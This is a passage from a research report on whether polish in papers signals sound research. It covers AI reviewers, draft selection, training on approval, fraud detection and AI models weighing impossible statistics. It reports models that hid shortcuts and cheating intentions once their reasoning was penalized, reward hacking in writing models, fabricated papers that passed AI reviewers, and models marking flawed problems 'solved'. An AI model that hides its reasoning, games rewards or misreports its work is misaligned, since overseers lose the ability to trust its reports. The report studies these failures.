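How much an author gains from a higher AI score depends on whether anyone acts on it. According to Cohen, human reviews at *Organization Science* correlated with editors' decisions, but AI-heavy reviews did not. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that about one in seven of the AAAI conference committee members and chairs who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation. For now, rewriting a paper for an AI reviewer may help authors less than the scores suggest.

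### Choosing among drafts

When a system runs a different experiment for each draft and keeps the best-scoring paper, the effect on the research depends on what the reviewer notices.

The best-known system with a built-in reviewer is the AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It thinks up ideas, writes and runs the code, drafts a paper and then reviews it. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe the reviewer, which combines five separate reviews into a final decision. They tested it on past conference papers and found that its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, matched that of human reviewers. But it makes different mistakes, as these likelihood ratios calculated from their error rates show:

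| Reviewer | Approves papers the conference accepted | Approves papers the conference rejected | Likelihood ratio of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 48% | 17% | 2.8 |
| AI reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 83% | 45% | 1.8 |
| AI reviewer, papers from 2025 | 83% | 52% | 1.6 |

The AI reviewer approves about half of the papers the conference rejected, so its approval is weaker evidence than a human reviewer's, even before anyone tries to exploit it. Its rejections are more useful, because it rejects only 17% of the papers the conference accepted.

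Yamada and colleagues used this reviewer to compare versions of their system, for example with different language models or more computing time. People, not the AI reviewer, chose which three papers to submit to a conference workshop, based on whether the topic fitted, whether the code correctly carried out the idea and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was right. Human reviewers at the workshop, which accepts 70% of submissions, gave one of the three scores high enough for acceptance. It is hard to know how the papers the AI reviewer scored highest would have done.

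In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested an earlier version of the AI Scientist with GPT-4o. They used a topic they knew well, the energy use of recommendation software. Five of the twelve research ideas failed because of coding errors. The other seven became papers, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers.

In one experiment, The AI Scientist was supposed to test a way of saving computing time when researchers evaluate a model by training it repeatedly on different parts of the data. The plan was to try four settings, but the code used the same one each time. The system also didn't rerun the standard method for comparison. In its paper, the new method looked more accurate than the standard one. Beel and colleagues call this impossible because the method can only save time.

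The built-in reviewer rejected all seven papers but missed every serious problem that Beel and colleagues had found. It often criticized the research for using a single small dataset, but the research did so only because Beel and colleagues had supplied just one. It also rejected nine of ten papers by human authors, including four that a conference had accepted, and the one paper it accepted was one the conference had rejected. A system that revised its papers to satisfy this reviewer would add datasets and theory but leave the invented numbers in place.

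These seven papers weren't polished either. Some had missing figures or repeated sections, and one still contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". They are evidence of what an AI reviewer overlooks, but not of what happens to polished papers after heavy selection.

Suppose that four in seven drafts contain wrong numbers, as in Beel and colleagues' test, and that a system keeps only drafts that score above a cut-off. Suppose also that scores for both kinds of draft follow bell curves with the same spread. Compared with correct drafts, drafts with wrong numbers score half a standard deviation lower on average if the reviewer tends to notice the errors, the same if it doesn't, and half a standard deviation higher if the errors make the results look more impressive. The table shows the share of kept drafts that have wrong numbers, with cut-offs measured from the average score of correct drafts.

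| Cut-off | Reviewer tends to notice errors | Reviewer doesn't notice | Errors make results look better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 1 standard deviation | 36% | 57% | 72% |
| 2 standard deviations | 27% | 57% | 80% |
| 3 standard deviations | 19% | 57% | 86% |

Selection makes the papers more reliable if the reviewer notices even some of the errors, but if it notices none, a high score is not evidence that the numbers are right. In the last column, higher scores go with less reliable papers, so stricter selection makes the selected papers worse.

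No study has measured which column describes real AI reviewers. The faulty comparison in Beel and colleagues' test belongs in the last column, because the mistake made the result look better. Li and colleagues' reviewers also gave higher scores to papers that emphasized favourable comparisons, and a paper with an inflated result has more favourable comparisons to emphasize. Other errors will make results look worse or just odd, so a reviewer might catch the error or mark the paper down.

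Selecting from many drafts is affordable. Beel and colleagues paid about $6 per paper to use GPT-4o, so a hundred drafts would have cost about $600.

The choice of reviewer also matters. Verma and colleagues used six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a 2017 language-processing conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. If a reviewer accepts everything, its verdicts put neither good nor bad pressure on authors, though an author could still use its numerical scores to rank drafts.

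### Training on approval

Selection throws away the drafts that score badly. Training changes the system that writes them, so everything it writes later is affected.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that training on human feedback made a model's answers more convincing to the people who judged them, but not more correct. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are right both before and after training. If people approve 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones before training, an approved answer has a 67% chance of being right. If they approve 45 right answers and 35 wrong ones afterward, the chance drops to 56%. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the change follows from the finding. In this example, approval is still evidence that an answer is right, but weaker evidence than before.

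The models in that experiment are old. More recent work has built most of the parts needed to train a research-writing system on reviewers' scores, though it has mostly trained the reviewer and the writer separately. *ReviewRL* (2025) trains an AI reviewer by rewarding ratings close to the average human rating of the same paper. A writing model trained on that reviewer's ratings would be optimizing for an imitation of peer review, including any bias toward polish. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) trains models to score scientific text against a set of written criteria. Even with those criteria, the training needed a length penalty, partly to prevent reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of scoring.

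*Writing-Zero* (2025) trained language models for general writing using another model's verdicts. Its main model's score on a public writing benchmark rose from 6.89 to 8.29. The paper crosses out some other benchmark scores as possibly inflated by reward hacking, including an 8.87, which is higher than the 8.68 of Writing-R1, one of the paper's own models. A reader who saw only the benchmark scores would therefore have preferred the suspect result.

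A more careful reward can reduce the problem. *R2-Write* (2026) trains a model to reflect on its drafts and revise them, but rewards it for doing so only if the final answer has also earned a reward. The model therefore gets no reward for well-structured reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. For research, this would mean rewarding a thorough methods section only after the analysis had passed a check. But if that check is another reviewer's opinion, the system is still being trained on approval.

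The most direct evidence of how training affects appearances comes from Google and concerns a model's written reasoning, not its papers. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google penalized shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Somebody who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

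These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the link weakened, assuming that the percentages are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, that no run contains more than one, and that runs without a shortcut always look clean. Before the penalty, 11.2% of runs with a shortcut also looked clean, so a clean appearance had a likelihood ratio of 8.9. With the penalty, 36.4% did, and the ratio fell to 2.7. If half of all runs contained a shortcut, the chance that a clean-looking run really was clean would fall from 90% to 73%. Clean reasoning was still good evidence by the standards of polish in papers, but much weaker than before the penalty.

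The result fits OpenAI's earlier *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which found that the company's models often wrote plainly in their reasoning that they were about to cheat on a task, making it easy for another model to catch them. When OpenAI penalized such thoughts, most of the cheating continued and the models hid their intentions. OpenAI recommended against strong pressure on what models write in their reasoning. Google likewise cites its accident as an example of why it avoids such penalties.

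In a paper, the equivalent of open reasoning is the limitations section and remarks such as "we excluded three outliers". Li and colleagues' AI reviewers gave lower scores to papers with more cautious claims. Training a system on those scores would discourage it from including caveats, much as Google's model was discouraged from mentioning its shortcuts. Whether its research would also improve depends on what else the training rewarded. Admissions of weakness are one of the few parts of a paper that an author gains nothing by faking, so readers would lose something valuable if they disappeared.

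### If stronger models improve both

A defender of polish can reply that better AI systems should both write better papers and do better research. A model that can check its own code will catch more of its errors, and one that is good at statistics will choose its methods well and describe them well. General progress in AI could then more than make up for any harm from the pressure for approval.

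Yamada and colleagues have some evidence for this. The AI Scientist's papers scored steadily higher with newer language models and with more computing time for experiments. The researchers expect future versions to improve as models do. But the scores came from their own AI reviewer. If that reviewer partly responds to presentation, as Li and colleagues' reviewers did, higher scores could reflect better writing, better research or both. Repeating Beel and colleagues' count of wrong numbers with each new model would be a fairer test.

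Even if the reply is right, it helps readers less than it seems to. Suppose an old model and a new one each write 100 papers. Of the old model's papers, 30 are sound and 40 are polished. Of the new model's, 80 are sound and 95 are polished. Within each model's output, polished papers are just as likely to be sound as unpolished ones.

| | Old model | New model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished papers | 40 | 95 | 135 |
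| Share of these that are sound | 30% | 80% | 65% |
| Unpolished papers | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Share of these that are sound | 30% | 80% | 34% |

A reader who can't tell the models apart should trust polished papers more, because most of them come from the better model. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5. Once she knows which model wrote a paper, its polish is no further evidence that the paper is sound. When everyone has switched to the new model, 80% of papers will be sound, but she will need something other than polish to identify the 20% that aren't.

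## What polish is worth when the author is hiding a flaw

An adversary, human or AI, hides a flaw on purpose and so knows which parts of the paper to clean up. A careless author doesn't know that the paper contains a mistake, and an author who writes for approval may never have looked for one.

### What an honest mistake leaves behind

Suppose a researcher accidentally loads the records of 40 patients twice. Her results table then counts 40 more patients than she reports recruiting, and some percentages no longer match the counts. She has no reason to adjust these numbers, because she doesn't know about the duplicates. If she notices that the numbers disagree, she will look for the cause and fix it. So if all the numbers in a paper agree, that is some evidence against this kind of error.

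Someone who duplicated the records on purpose would change the recruitment figure to match. An author hiding a flaw removes the inconsistency that would reveal it and keeps the flaw, which an honest author would have fixed on finding the inconsistency.

Suppose that of 100 papers, 79 are sound, 20 contain an honest error and 1 contains a concealed flaw. Suppose also that 10 of the papers with an honest error have an inconsistency that a reader can see, and that no other paper does. A reader who discards every inconsistent paper keeps 90, of which 10 contain an honest error and 1 contains a concealed flaw. The risk of an honest error has fallen from 20% to 11%, but the risk of a concealed flaw has risen from 1% to 1.1%.

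Authors who hide a flaw can remove only the traces they think of. The Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel fabricated data for 55 of his publications. His studies followed the accepted form of hypothesis, test and result, as *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)* notes, but he had often collected no data. According to *Tools of the data detective*, three young researchers reported him after noticing anomalies in his data files, such as many duplicated rows. People were already suspicious because his results seemed too perfect. A reader of only one of the papers would have had little chance of noticing either problem.

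### When honest and concealing authors choose the same polish

This situation is a signalling game, like Spence's model of education. As before, B is what an author gains from being trusted and C is the effort polish takes, with separate values for honest and concealing authors. A concealing author also has a probability q of being exposed and losing L. Honest authors polish their papers if B exceeds C(honest), and concealing authors do so if B exceeds C(concealing) + qL.

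If both conditions hold, everyone submits a polished paper and the reader learns nothing from the polish. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. Neither kind of author gains by leaving the paper rough, because readers would trust it less. The two kinds of author separate only when

C(honest) < B < C(concealing) + qL

Detailed reporting can be evidence of good research because inventing details takes work, but when an author is hiding a flaw, the risk of exposure matters much more than the work. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a publication is worth 300 hours to its author and a convincing fake takes 40 hours to write. If an exposed author would lose 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work, faking is worthwhile unless the risk of exposure is above 13%. If a language model cuts the writing to one hour, that threshold rises only to 15%. Faster writing makes concealment a little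 more attractive, but an author who expected to get away with it would have been willing to spend the 40 hours.

Polish may even help an author who is hiding a flaw more than it helps an honest one. If readers check polished papers less often, as Nguyen's account of clarity implies, then polish lowers q. An honest author has little to fear from a check and may skip the last round of editing.

### How much suspicion polish justifies

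Suppose 1% of authors are concealing a flaw, and 95% of their papers are polished, compared with 70% of everyone else's. These are the numbers for 10,000 papers:

| | Concealing a flaw | Not concealing one | Total | Share concealing a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 95 | 6,930 | 7,025 | 1.35% |
| Unpolished | 5 | 2,970 | 2,975 | 0.17% |
| All papers | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

A polished paper has a 1.35% chance of containing a concealed flaw, slightly more than the 1% for papers in general. It would therefore be a mistake to take polish as reassurance that nothing is concealed, but accusing every polished paper's author would mean 73 false accusations for each correct one. Even if every author hiding a flaw polished perfectly, the probability would reach only 1.42%, because so many other papers are polished too.

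The 1% starting rate affects the result more than the polish does, and nobody knows the true rate well. *The Psychology of Scientific Fraud* (Zubaly, 2024) cites a 2009 analysis by Fanelli that pooled seven surveys, in which about 2% of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. The share of affected papers could be higher, because some respondents will have lied, or lower, because a scientist who did it once may also have written fifty honest papers. The podcast Everything Hertz discusses an estimate by one of its hosts, James Heathers, that one in seven papers is fake. With the same polishing rates, the chance that a polished paper conceals a flaw is 2.7% if the base rate is 2%, and 18% if it is one in seven. An 18% chance would be a good reason to check a paper before relying on it, although most of that suspicion would come from the base rate.

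Polish can be evidence that a paper is sound even when it doesn't help rule out deliberate concealment. In the report's first example, a polished paper had a 75% chance of being sound. If one of the 40 unsound papers comes from an adversary and has a 95% chance of being polished, a polished paper's chance of being sound drops only to 74%. A civil servant choosing ten papers for a briefing can mostly ignore adversaries this rare, but not if her decision depends on a single paper whose author had a strong motive to deceive.

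### Traces in the language of fraud

Fraudulent authors may leave traces in their prose that they don't know about. Markowitz and Hancock (2014), in *Linguistic Traces of a Scientific Fraud*, compared 24 fraudulent papers by Stapel with 25 of his genuine ones. He was first author of all of them, so differences between authors can't explain much of the result. These are some of the words he used, per 10,000 words of text:

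| Type of word | Fraudulent papers | Genuine papers |
|---|---|---|
| Methods ("pattern", "procedure") | 48 | 30 |
| Certainty ("explicit", "precise") | 49 | 34 |
| Amplifiers ("extreme", "profoundly") | 70 | 59 |
| Diminishers ("somewhat", "merely") | 12 | 16 |
| Adjectives | 973 | 1,018 |

Stapel used more methodological language in his fabricated papers than in his genuine ones. He also used more words of certainty, which Herzenstein and colleagues found more often in studies that replicated, so a reader who had learned to trust such words would have been more inclined to trust the fabricated papers. A statistical model based on these and similar features classified 71% of his papers correctly. It wrongly labelled 7 of the 25 genuine papers as fraudulent, and Markowitz and Hancock advised against using it to identify fraud.

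*Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2016) looked for a more general pattern. It compared 253 papers retracted for data fraud, mostly biomedical, with 253 unretracted papers matched by journal, year and, where possible, keywords. Each paper got a score on an obfuscation index, which rises with jargon, abstract wording and causal terms and falls with readability and positive words. The fraudulent papers scored higher than both the unretracted papers and 62 papers retracted for other reasons, such as ethics violations, so the pattern isn't common to all retracted work. They also had about 3.5 more references on average, and papers with more references tended to be more obfuscated. Markowitz and Hancock think the obfuscation was meant to make the fraudulent papers harder to check.

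The manipulator Nguyen describes makes things feel clear so that the audience stops asking questions. If Markowitz and Hancock are right about the motive, the fraudulent authors they studied instead wrote unclearly to tire their readers out.

The difference is far too small to notice while reading. Markowitz told Quartz, in *Scientists commit fraud more often than you think*, that fraudulent papers had about 60 more jargon-like words than the others, in papers averaging about 4,000 words. A model using the five parts of the index flagged 60% of the fraudulent papers and 46% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. If 1% of papers are fraudulent, a flagged paper has a 1.3% chance of being fraudulent, hardly different from the result for polish in the invented example.

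Even this may overstate what prose reveals. The sample contains only detected frauds, and better liars may write differently. More of the fraudulent papers came from Asia (79, against 42 of the controls), so some of the difference could come from authors writing in a second language. Markowitz and Hancock found no sign that the effect of fraud varied between continents, but that doesn't show how large the effect would be if both groups had the same mix of authors. Zubaly's undergraduate thesis matched papers more closely, on factors including gender, country and institutional prestige, and found no significant difference in obfuscation, certainty or number of references. But with only 88 papers, it could easily have missed an effect of the size Markowitz and Hancock reported.

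Mass-produced fraud seems much easier to recognize. In *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct*, Bless, Waldis and colleagues found distinctive phrases and more repetition in retracted papers. Their best models scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall when detecting papers from paper mills, which produce counterfeit articles. A model can learn from hundreds of similar examples when a paper mill reuses phrases, but it has almost nothing to learn from when an author hides one flaw in an otherwise genuine paper.

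### Data that the authors couldn't audit

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were trying against COVID-19. It appeared to cover 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals, as *Antimalarial and cytotoxic drugs on COVID-19 and the cardiovascular burden* recounts, and its data came from Surgisphere, a small American company. The study linked the drugs to lower survival, and the World Health Organization paused its own hydroxychloroquine trial in response.

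Within a week, more than 200 researchers and doctors had signed an open letter questioning the study. They found the numbers of cases and deaths, and the level of detail, implausible. The dataset had also placed an Asian hospital in Australia. One signatory was most alarmed that hardly anyone had heard of such a large database. In early June, three of the four authors retracted the paper because, according to *COVID-19 therapeutics*, they could not complete an independent audit of the data. Surgisphere had declined to share the full dataset, citing client agreements. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a second paper based on the company's data, and *The Lancet*'s editor called the hydroxychloroquine study a fabrication.

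The three authors who asked for the retraction said they could no longer vouch for the data. Signs of care in a paper may therefore come from people who were careful but had to rely on data they couldn't inspect. A reader who judges a team by its prose learns about whoever wrote it, and someone else may be responsible for the flaw.

The critics made more progress by comparing the paper with what they knew about hospitals. People who knew how hard it is to collect so many detailed records, particularly in Africa, saw the study's size and precision as a warning, although these qualities usually make a study look stronger. A civil servant without that knowledge would probably have found them impressive.

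Part of the retracted paper's conclusion was right. It reported no apparent benefit from hydroxychloroquine, and on 5 June investigators in RECOVERY, a large randomized trial, announced that the drug had not reduced deaths among hospital patients. The paper still wasn't sound research, because nobody could show that its data were real.

### A preregistration that reviewers could have checked

Readers of the hydroxychloroquine study could not inspect its data, but in a more recent case the relevant files were public. In 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by Protzko and colleagues on whether rigorous methods make findings easier to replicate. Four laboratories had spent six years testing each other's discoveries, using large samples, preregistration and open materials. The Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working* announced that effects in the replications of 16 findings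 averaged 97% of the original size, compared with about 50% in earlier projects. The center's executive director co-wrote the paper by Protzko and colleagues.

The paper stated that "all confirmatory tests, replications and analyses were preregistered" and linked to the files. In their critique, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer reported that nobody had preregistered the analysis behind the main claim. The project originally set out to test whether studying an effect could itself cause the effect to shrink. It found no support for this, and the published paper moved most of those results to the supplement and focused on replicability.

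In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, a computer scientist who blogs as Jessica (2023) followed the link and searched the project's files. She found two analysis plans, from 2018 and 2019, but neither described the main analysis of replicability. She concluded that for many readers and reviewers "some signal of rigor suffices" even without the evidence for it, and suggested that the authors' reputations might have made reviewers less inclined to look. Readers who don't open a link to a preregistration learn little more from it than from the word "preregistered", which was equally common in good and bad work in Bramley and colleagues' trials.

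The journal retracted the paper in 2024 after an investigation that lasted more than seven months. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the retraction notice, which lists misstated hypotheses, missing preregistration, measures chosen with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting. Jessica, who had become one of the reviewers in the investigation, thought retraction was clearly right. She also points out that two of the original reviewers had complained about the lack of detail on the pilot studies, so peer review had found part of the problem, but the journal published the paper anyway.

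People disagree about whether this was concealment. The notice covers what the authors stated and left out, but not their intent. In a comment on Jessica's post, one critic rejected the idea that it was an "embarrassing mistake", though Jessica had earlier allowed that even the inventors of rigorous practices can make mistakes. Another commenter observed that many published papers have similar faults but never attract this much scrutiny. Readers don't have to know the intent to decide how much to trust such a paper. Whether the false statement was a mistake or a deception, they could have discovered it by opening the files but not by reading the prose.

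### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

These cases don't show how often fabricated papers get through, because undetected frauds don't appear in the record. To test this directly, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, had GPT-5 write machine learning papers reporting experiments that nobody had run, and gave them to three AI reviewers (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1). They used 200 real submissions to the ICLR 2025 conference to set two acceptance thresholds. The stricter one was meant to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. Papers above the looser one had at least an even chance of acceptance by the conference.

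Across six sets of fabricated papers, the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% at the stricter threshold and between 49% and 82% at the looser one. At the stricter threshold, a fabricated paper was at least as likely to pass as a typical real submission, and about twice as likely in the most successful set, so approval by these reviewers was no evidence against fabrication.

At least one reviewer raised a concern about integrity in 31% to 52% of the papers, depending on the set. Nearly all of these warnings came from o3, which still gave an accepting score to a quarter to a half of the papers it had warned about. The other two reviewers often did the same, but they flagged too few papers for their percentages to mean much. An editor who looked only at the scores would have missed warnings in the text of the reviews.

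Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to check for fabrication as part of the review. They used 50 real submissions and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers with at least one integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. They also tried asking the models only to detect fabrication, without writing a review:

| Model and task | Flagged fabricated papers | Flagged real papers | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
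|---|---|---|---|
| o3, as part of a review | 82% | 45% | 1.8 |
| o3, detection only | 98% | 84% | 1.2 |
| o4-mini, detection only | 64% | 74% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1, detection only | 24% | 12% | 2.0 |

When asked to review papers, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 caught none of the fabricated ones. GPT-4.1's ratio of 2.0 comes from about 12 flagged fabrications and 6 flagged real papers, so it could easily be luck. If 1% of submissions were fabricated, a flag from o3 during a review would raise the probability that a paper was fabricated to only 1.8%. An editor could use such a flag to decide which papers to check first, but it would be too weak to support an accusation.

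Newer models may do better than these three. The reviewers read only the text and couldn't run code or ask for data. None of them were human, so the results can't show whether people would have been fooled. In other ways, the test was easy for the reviewers. GPT-5 never saw their comments, so it couldn't revise its papers to satisfy them, as a determined author would. Its papers were also entirely fabricated, whereas a dishonest human author may need to hide only one false number among many true ones.

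AI systems that do research could also sabotage it and still write a clean report. Almost nothing is known about how often this happens outside tests that researchers design to provoke misconduct, such as the integrity dilemmas that Liu and colleagues cite.

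## Can human and machine readers separate substance from appearance?

A reader who hears that polish has become less reliable can trust every paper less, or she can lower her trust in flawed papers more than in sound ones, which Pradhan and Goley call selective discernment. Suppose that 60 of 100 papers are sound and she relies on 80% of each kind. If a warning about AI-written research makes her rely on only 50% of each, she will use 50 papers instead of 80, and 60% of them will be sound, as before. If she instead relies on 75% of the sound papers and 30% of the flawed ones, she will use 57 papers, and 79% of them will be sound. Weighing polish by how authors produced it helps only readers who can tell sound papers from flawed ones in roughly this way.

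### Human readers

Pradhan and Goley cite two experiments showing that technical details can impress people even when they add nothing. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) found that meaningless equations made non-experts think more highly of research. *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg and colleagues, 2008) found that irrelevant neuroscience terms made flawed explanations more convincing. The civil servant is also a non-expert when she reads outside her own subject.

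Specialists whose job is to find errors miss most of them too. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment in which investigators put nine significant errors into manuscripts of randomized trials. Peer reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found at most one.

### Four sources and an impossible figure

Pradhan and Goley tested six AI models as readers in a simulated workplace chat. Four sources disagreed about a number, and the model, acting as an assistant, had to give one best estimate. The number was a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease. The sources were a senior colleague, an outside institution such as a bank, a third party such as a customer, and an internal analyst. The models were Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen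 32B and OLMo 3.1.

The analyst's message came in six versions. One was a bare claim. Two described a suitable method, one with valid statistics and one with none, and a fourth described the same method with impossible statistics. The last two used jargon from a method that didn't fit the task, one with statistics and one without.

To measure how far a model followed the analyst, Pradhan and Goley used a Source Preference Index:

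SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's and c is the average of the other three. Suppose the analyst estimates retention at 75% and the others estimate 45%, 48% and 45%, which average 46%. A model estimate of 46% then scores 0, 75% scores 1, and 60.5% scores 0.5.

Each scenario included an impossible statistic. The retention scenario had the 0.06-point confidence interval described earlier, which was nearly sixty times too narrow for its sample. The advertising scenario had a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the real division with all the possible ones can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or 0.00029. The disease prevalence scenario had a correlation of 0.97 between data sources too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

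When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a suitable method moved the models' estimates most of the way towards the analyst's. Adding valid statistics moved them further, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that additional shift. A rational reader would give impossible statistics no extra weight. Irrelevant jargon had very little effect, so technical vocabulary alone doesn't explain the shift. Pradhan and Goley accept that a valid method is a good reason to give a source more weight. The error is failing to check the reported numbers against that method.

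Information about who was speaking had much less effect on the models. Describing a suitable method with valid statistics raised the index by 0.45 over a bare claim, whereas disclosing conflicts of interest changed it by 0.02 and mentioning the colleague's seniority didn't change it at all. This is discouraging for the view that polish should count according to its origin, because the models barely used the information they had about it.

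### Which flaws the models recognized

The 74% combines three scenarios with very different results. Pradhan and Goley also gave each model the analyst's message on its own and asked for a statistical review. The models criticized every message, including the valid ones, so the useful measure is how often they named the flaw. The table gives averages across the six models. Influence is the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, so 25% would mean equal weighting.

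| | Retention | Advertising | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that named the impossible statistic | 99% | 8% | 78% |
| Influence of a bare claim | 23% | 39% | 37% |
| Suitable method, no statistics | 42% | 64% | 65% |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | 47% | 79% | 79% |

In the retention scenario, where nearly every review caught the flaw, the impossible interval kept only about 30% of the extra influence that valid statistics brought. Opus and Sonnet gave the analyst exactly as much influence with the impossible interval as with no statistics, which is what a rational reader would do. (These shares include chats in which other sources agreed with the analyst, while the 74% comes from chats in which the analyst stood alone.)

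The advertising result mostly reflects a failure to detect the error. The models rarely recognized the impossible p-value even during a review, so they usually couldn't account for it when they combined the sources. Disease prevalence is the clearest case of models detecting an error but failing to apply that ability. Five of the six models usually identified the impossible correlation on its own, yet the analyst had more influence with it than with a valid one. A correlation of 0.97 looks like better evidence than 0.71 unless the reader checks whether it is possible.

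### Noticing a flaw and using the source anyway

Some models questioned the impossible figures while combining the sources. In the retention scenario, Opus did so in 15% of trials, Haiku in 24% and Sonnet in 29%. In the other two scenarios, the rates were below 7%. When the models questioned the retention figure, Opus still endorsed the analyst 65% of the time, Haiku 77% and Sonnet 48%.

In one trial the analyst put retention at 49% and the other sources averaged about 82%. Sonnet called the interval suspicious and wrote that "something seems off", but it still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52–55%, an index of 0.82 to 0.91. A reader who suspects that a figure is impossible should at least move back towards the other three sources, and Sonnet hardly did. Endorsing the analyst can still be right, because an analyst can mistype an interval and have a sound estimate.

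To find out why, Pradhan and Goley trained linear probes on the two open models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one piece of information from a model's internal activity. When the claim appeared alone, probes trained in one scenario separated valid from impossible statistics in another, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing. In the four-source chat, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56, but probes for whether the method suited the task still scored 0.83 and 0.92. Apparently these models encode whether a message sounds methodologically competent by default, but compute whether its numbers are possible only when the task requires it. The models could still encode the validity of the statistics in the four-source chat in a form too complicated for the probes to detect.

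Newer models can also notice a flaw without acting on it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems that they had made impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one, a beam's gauge reading contradicted the physics. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them about flaws. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 combined replies. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected version of the problem and still marked the original as solved. Someone who read only the status would miss the flaw, a problem that also arose with the scores in Jiang and colleagues' test.

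Still, 12 failures in 90 is a low rate, and it has fallen quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 of the 30 impossible problems, Opus 5 rejected 23, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra rejected all 30. Haiku 4.5, the only one of these models that Pradhan and Goley also tested, rejected 2. Pradhan and Goley's results therefore probably exaggerate the problem for current models, although it is easier to be careful with a mechanics problem that has one flaw and no competing sources.

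### What a warning does

Models may know how to check figures but not do it, so Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions. Asking the models to think critically made no meaningful difference. Asking them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent helped Opus distinguish valid from impossible figures, but did little for most of the other models. The third was a checklist that named the kinds of flaw in the experiment, such as intervals too narrow for the sample size. It was deliberately unrealistic, because a real user doesn't know the flaw in advance.

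These are the index scores when the analyst stood alone:

| Model | Impossible, no warning | Valid, no warning | Impossible, checklist | Valid, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

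Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings produce blanket scepticism instead of selective discernment, because the models that lost trust in impossible statistics also lost trust in valid ones. That is a strict standard, given that the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. GPT-5.4 came close to discernment, losing 0.22 on impossible statistics and only 0.04 on valid ones. Opus and Sonnet lost much more trust in valid statistics. The other three models trusted valid statistics more than before, but OLMo and Qwen also trusted impossible ones more. A very specific warning therefore improves discernment somewhat, with side effects that vary by model.

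Yang and Wang found a similar tradeoff. They retested four models from one provider, this time offering "flawed" as a possible status and asking for the defect and the reason. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

### When the task is to check

AI readers seem to do better when they judge a single claim against its evidence. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models decide whether a table or figure from a paper supported a claim. They also had a language model rewrite the claims in ways researchers commonly request, for example to fix grammar, improve flow or sound more convincing to reviewers. Most models were about as accurate on the rewritten claims as on the originals. The version meant to convince reviewers even made every model slightly less likely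 to accept claims that the evidence supported.

Rewriting claims in a more cautious tone had the opposite effect, raising the chance of acceptance by about 4 percentage points when the evidence supported the claim and 6 points when the evidence contradicted it. Caveats are part of the style of careful research, so this is a small case of polish helping false claims more than true ones. Some of the increase may be reasonable, since "approximately 46.6%" is true of more values than "46.6%". Human annotators judged that about 82% of the rewrites they examined kept the original meaning, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that language models significantly change a text's meaning even when told to edit only the grammar.

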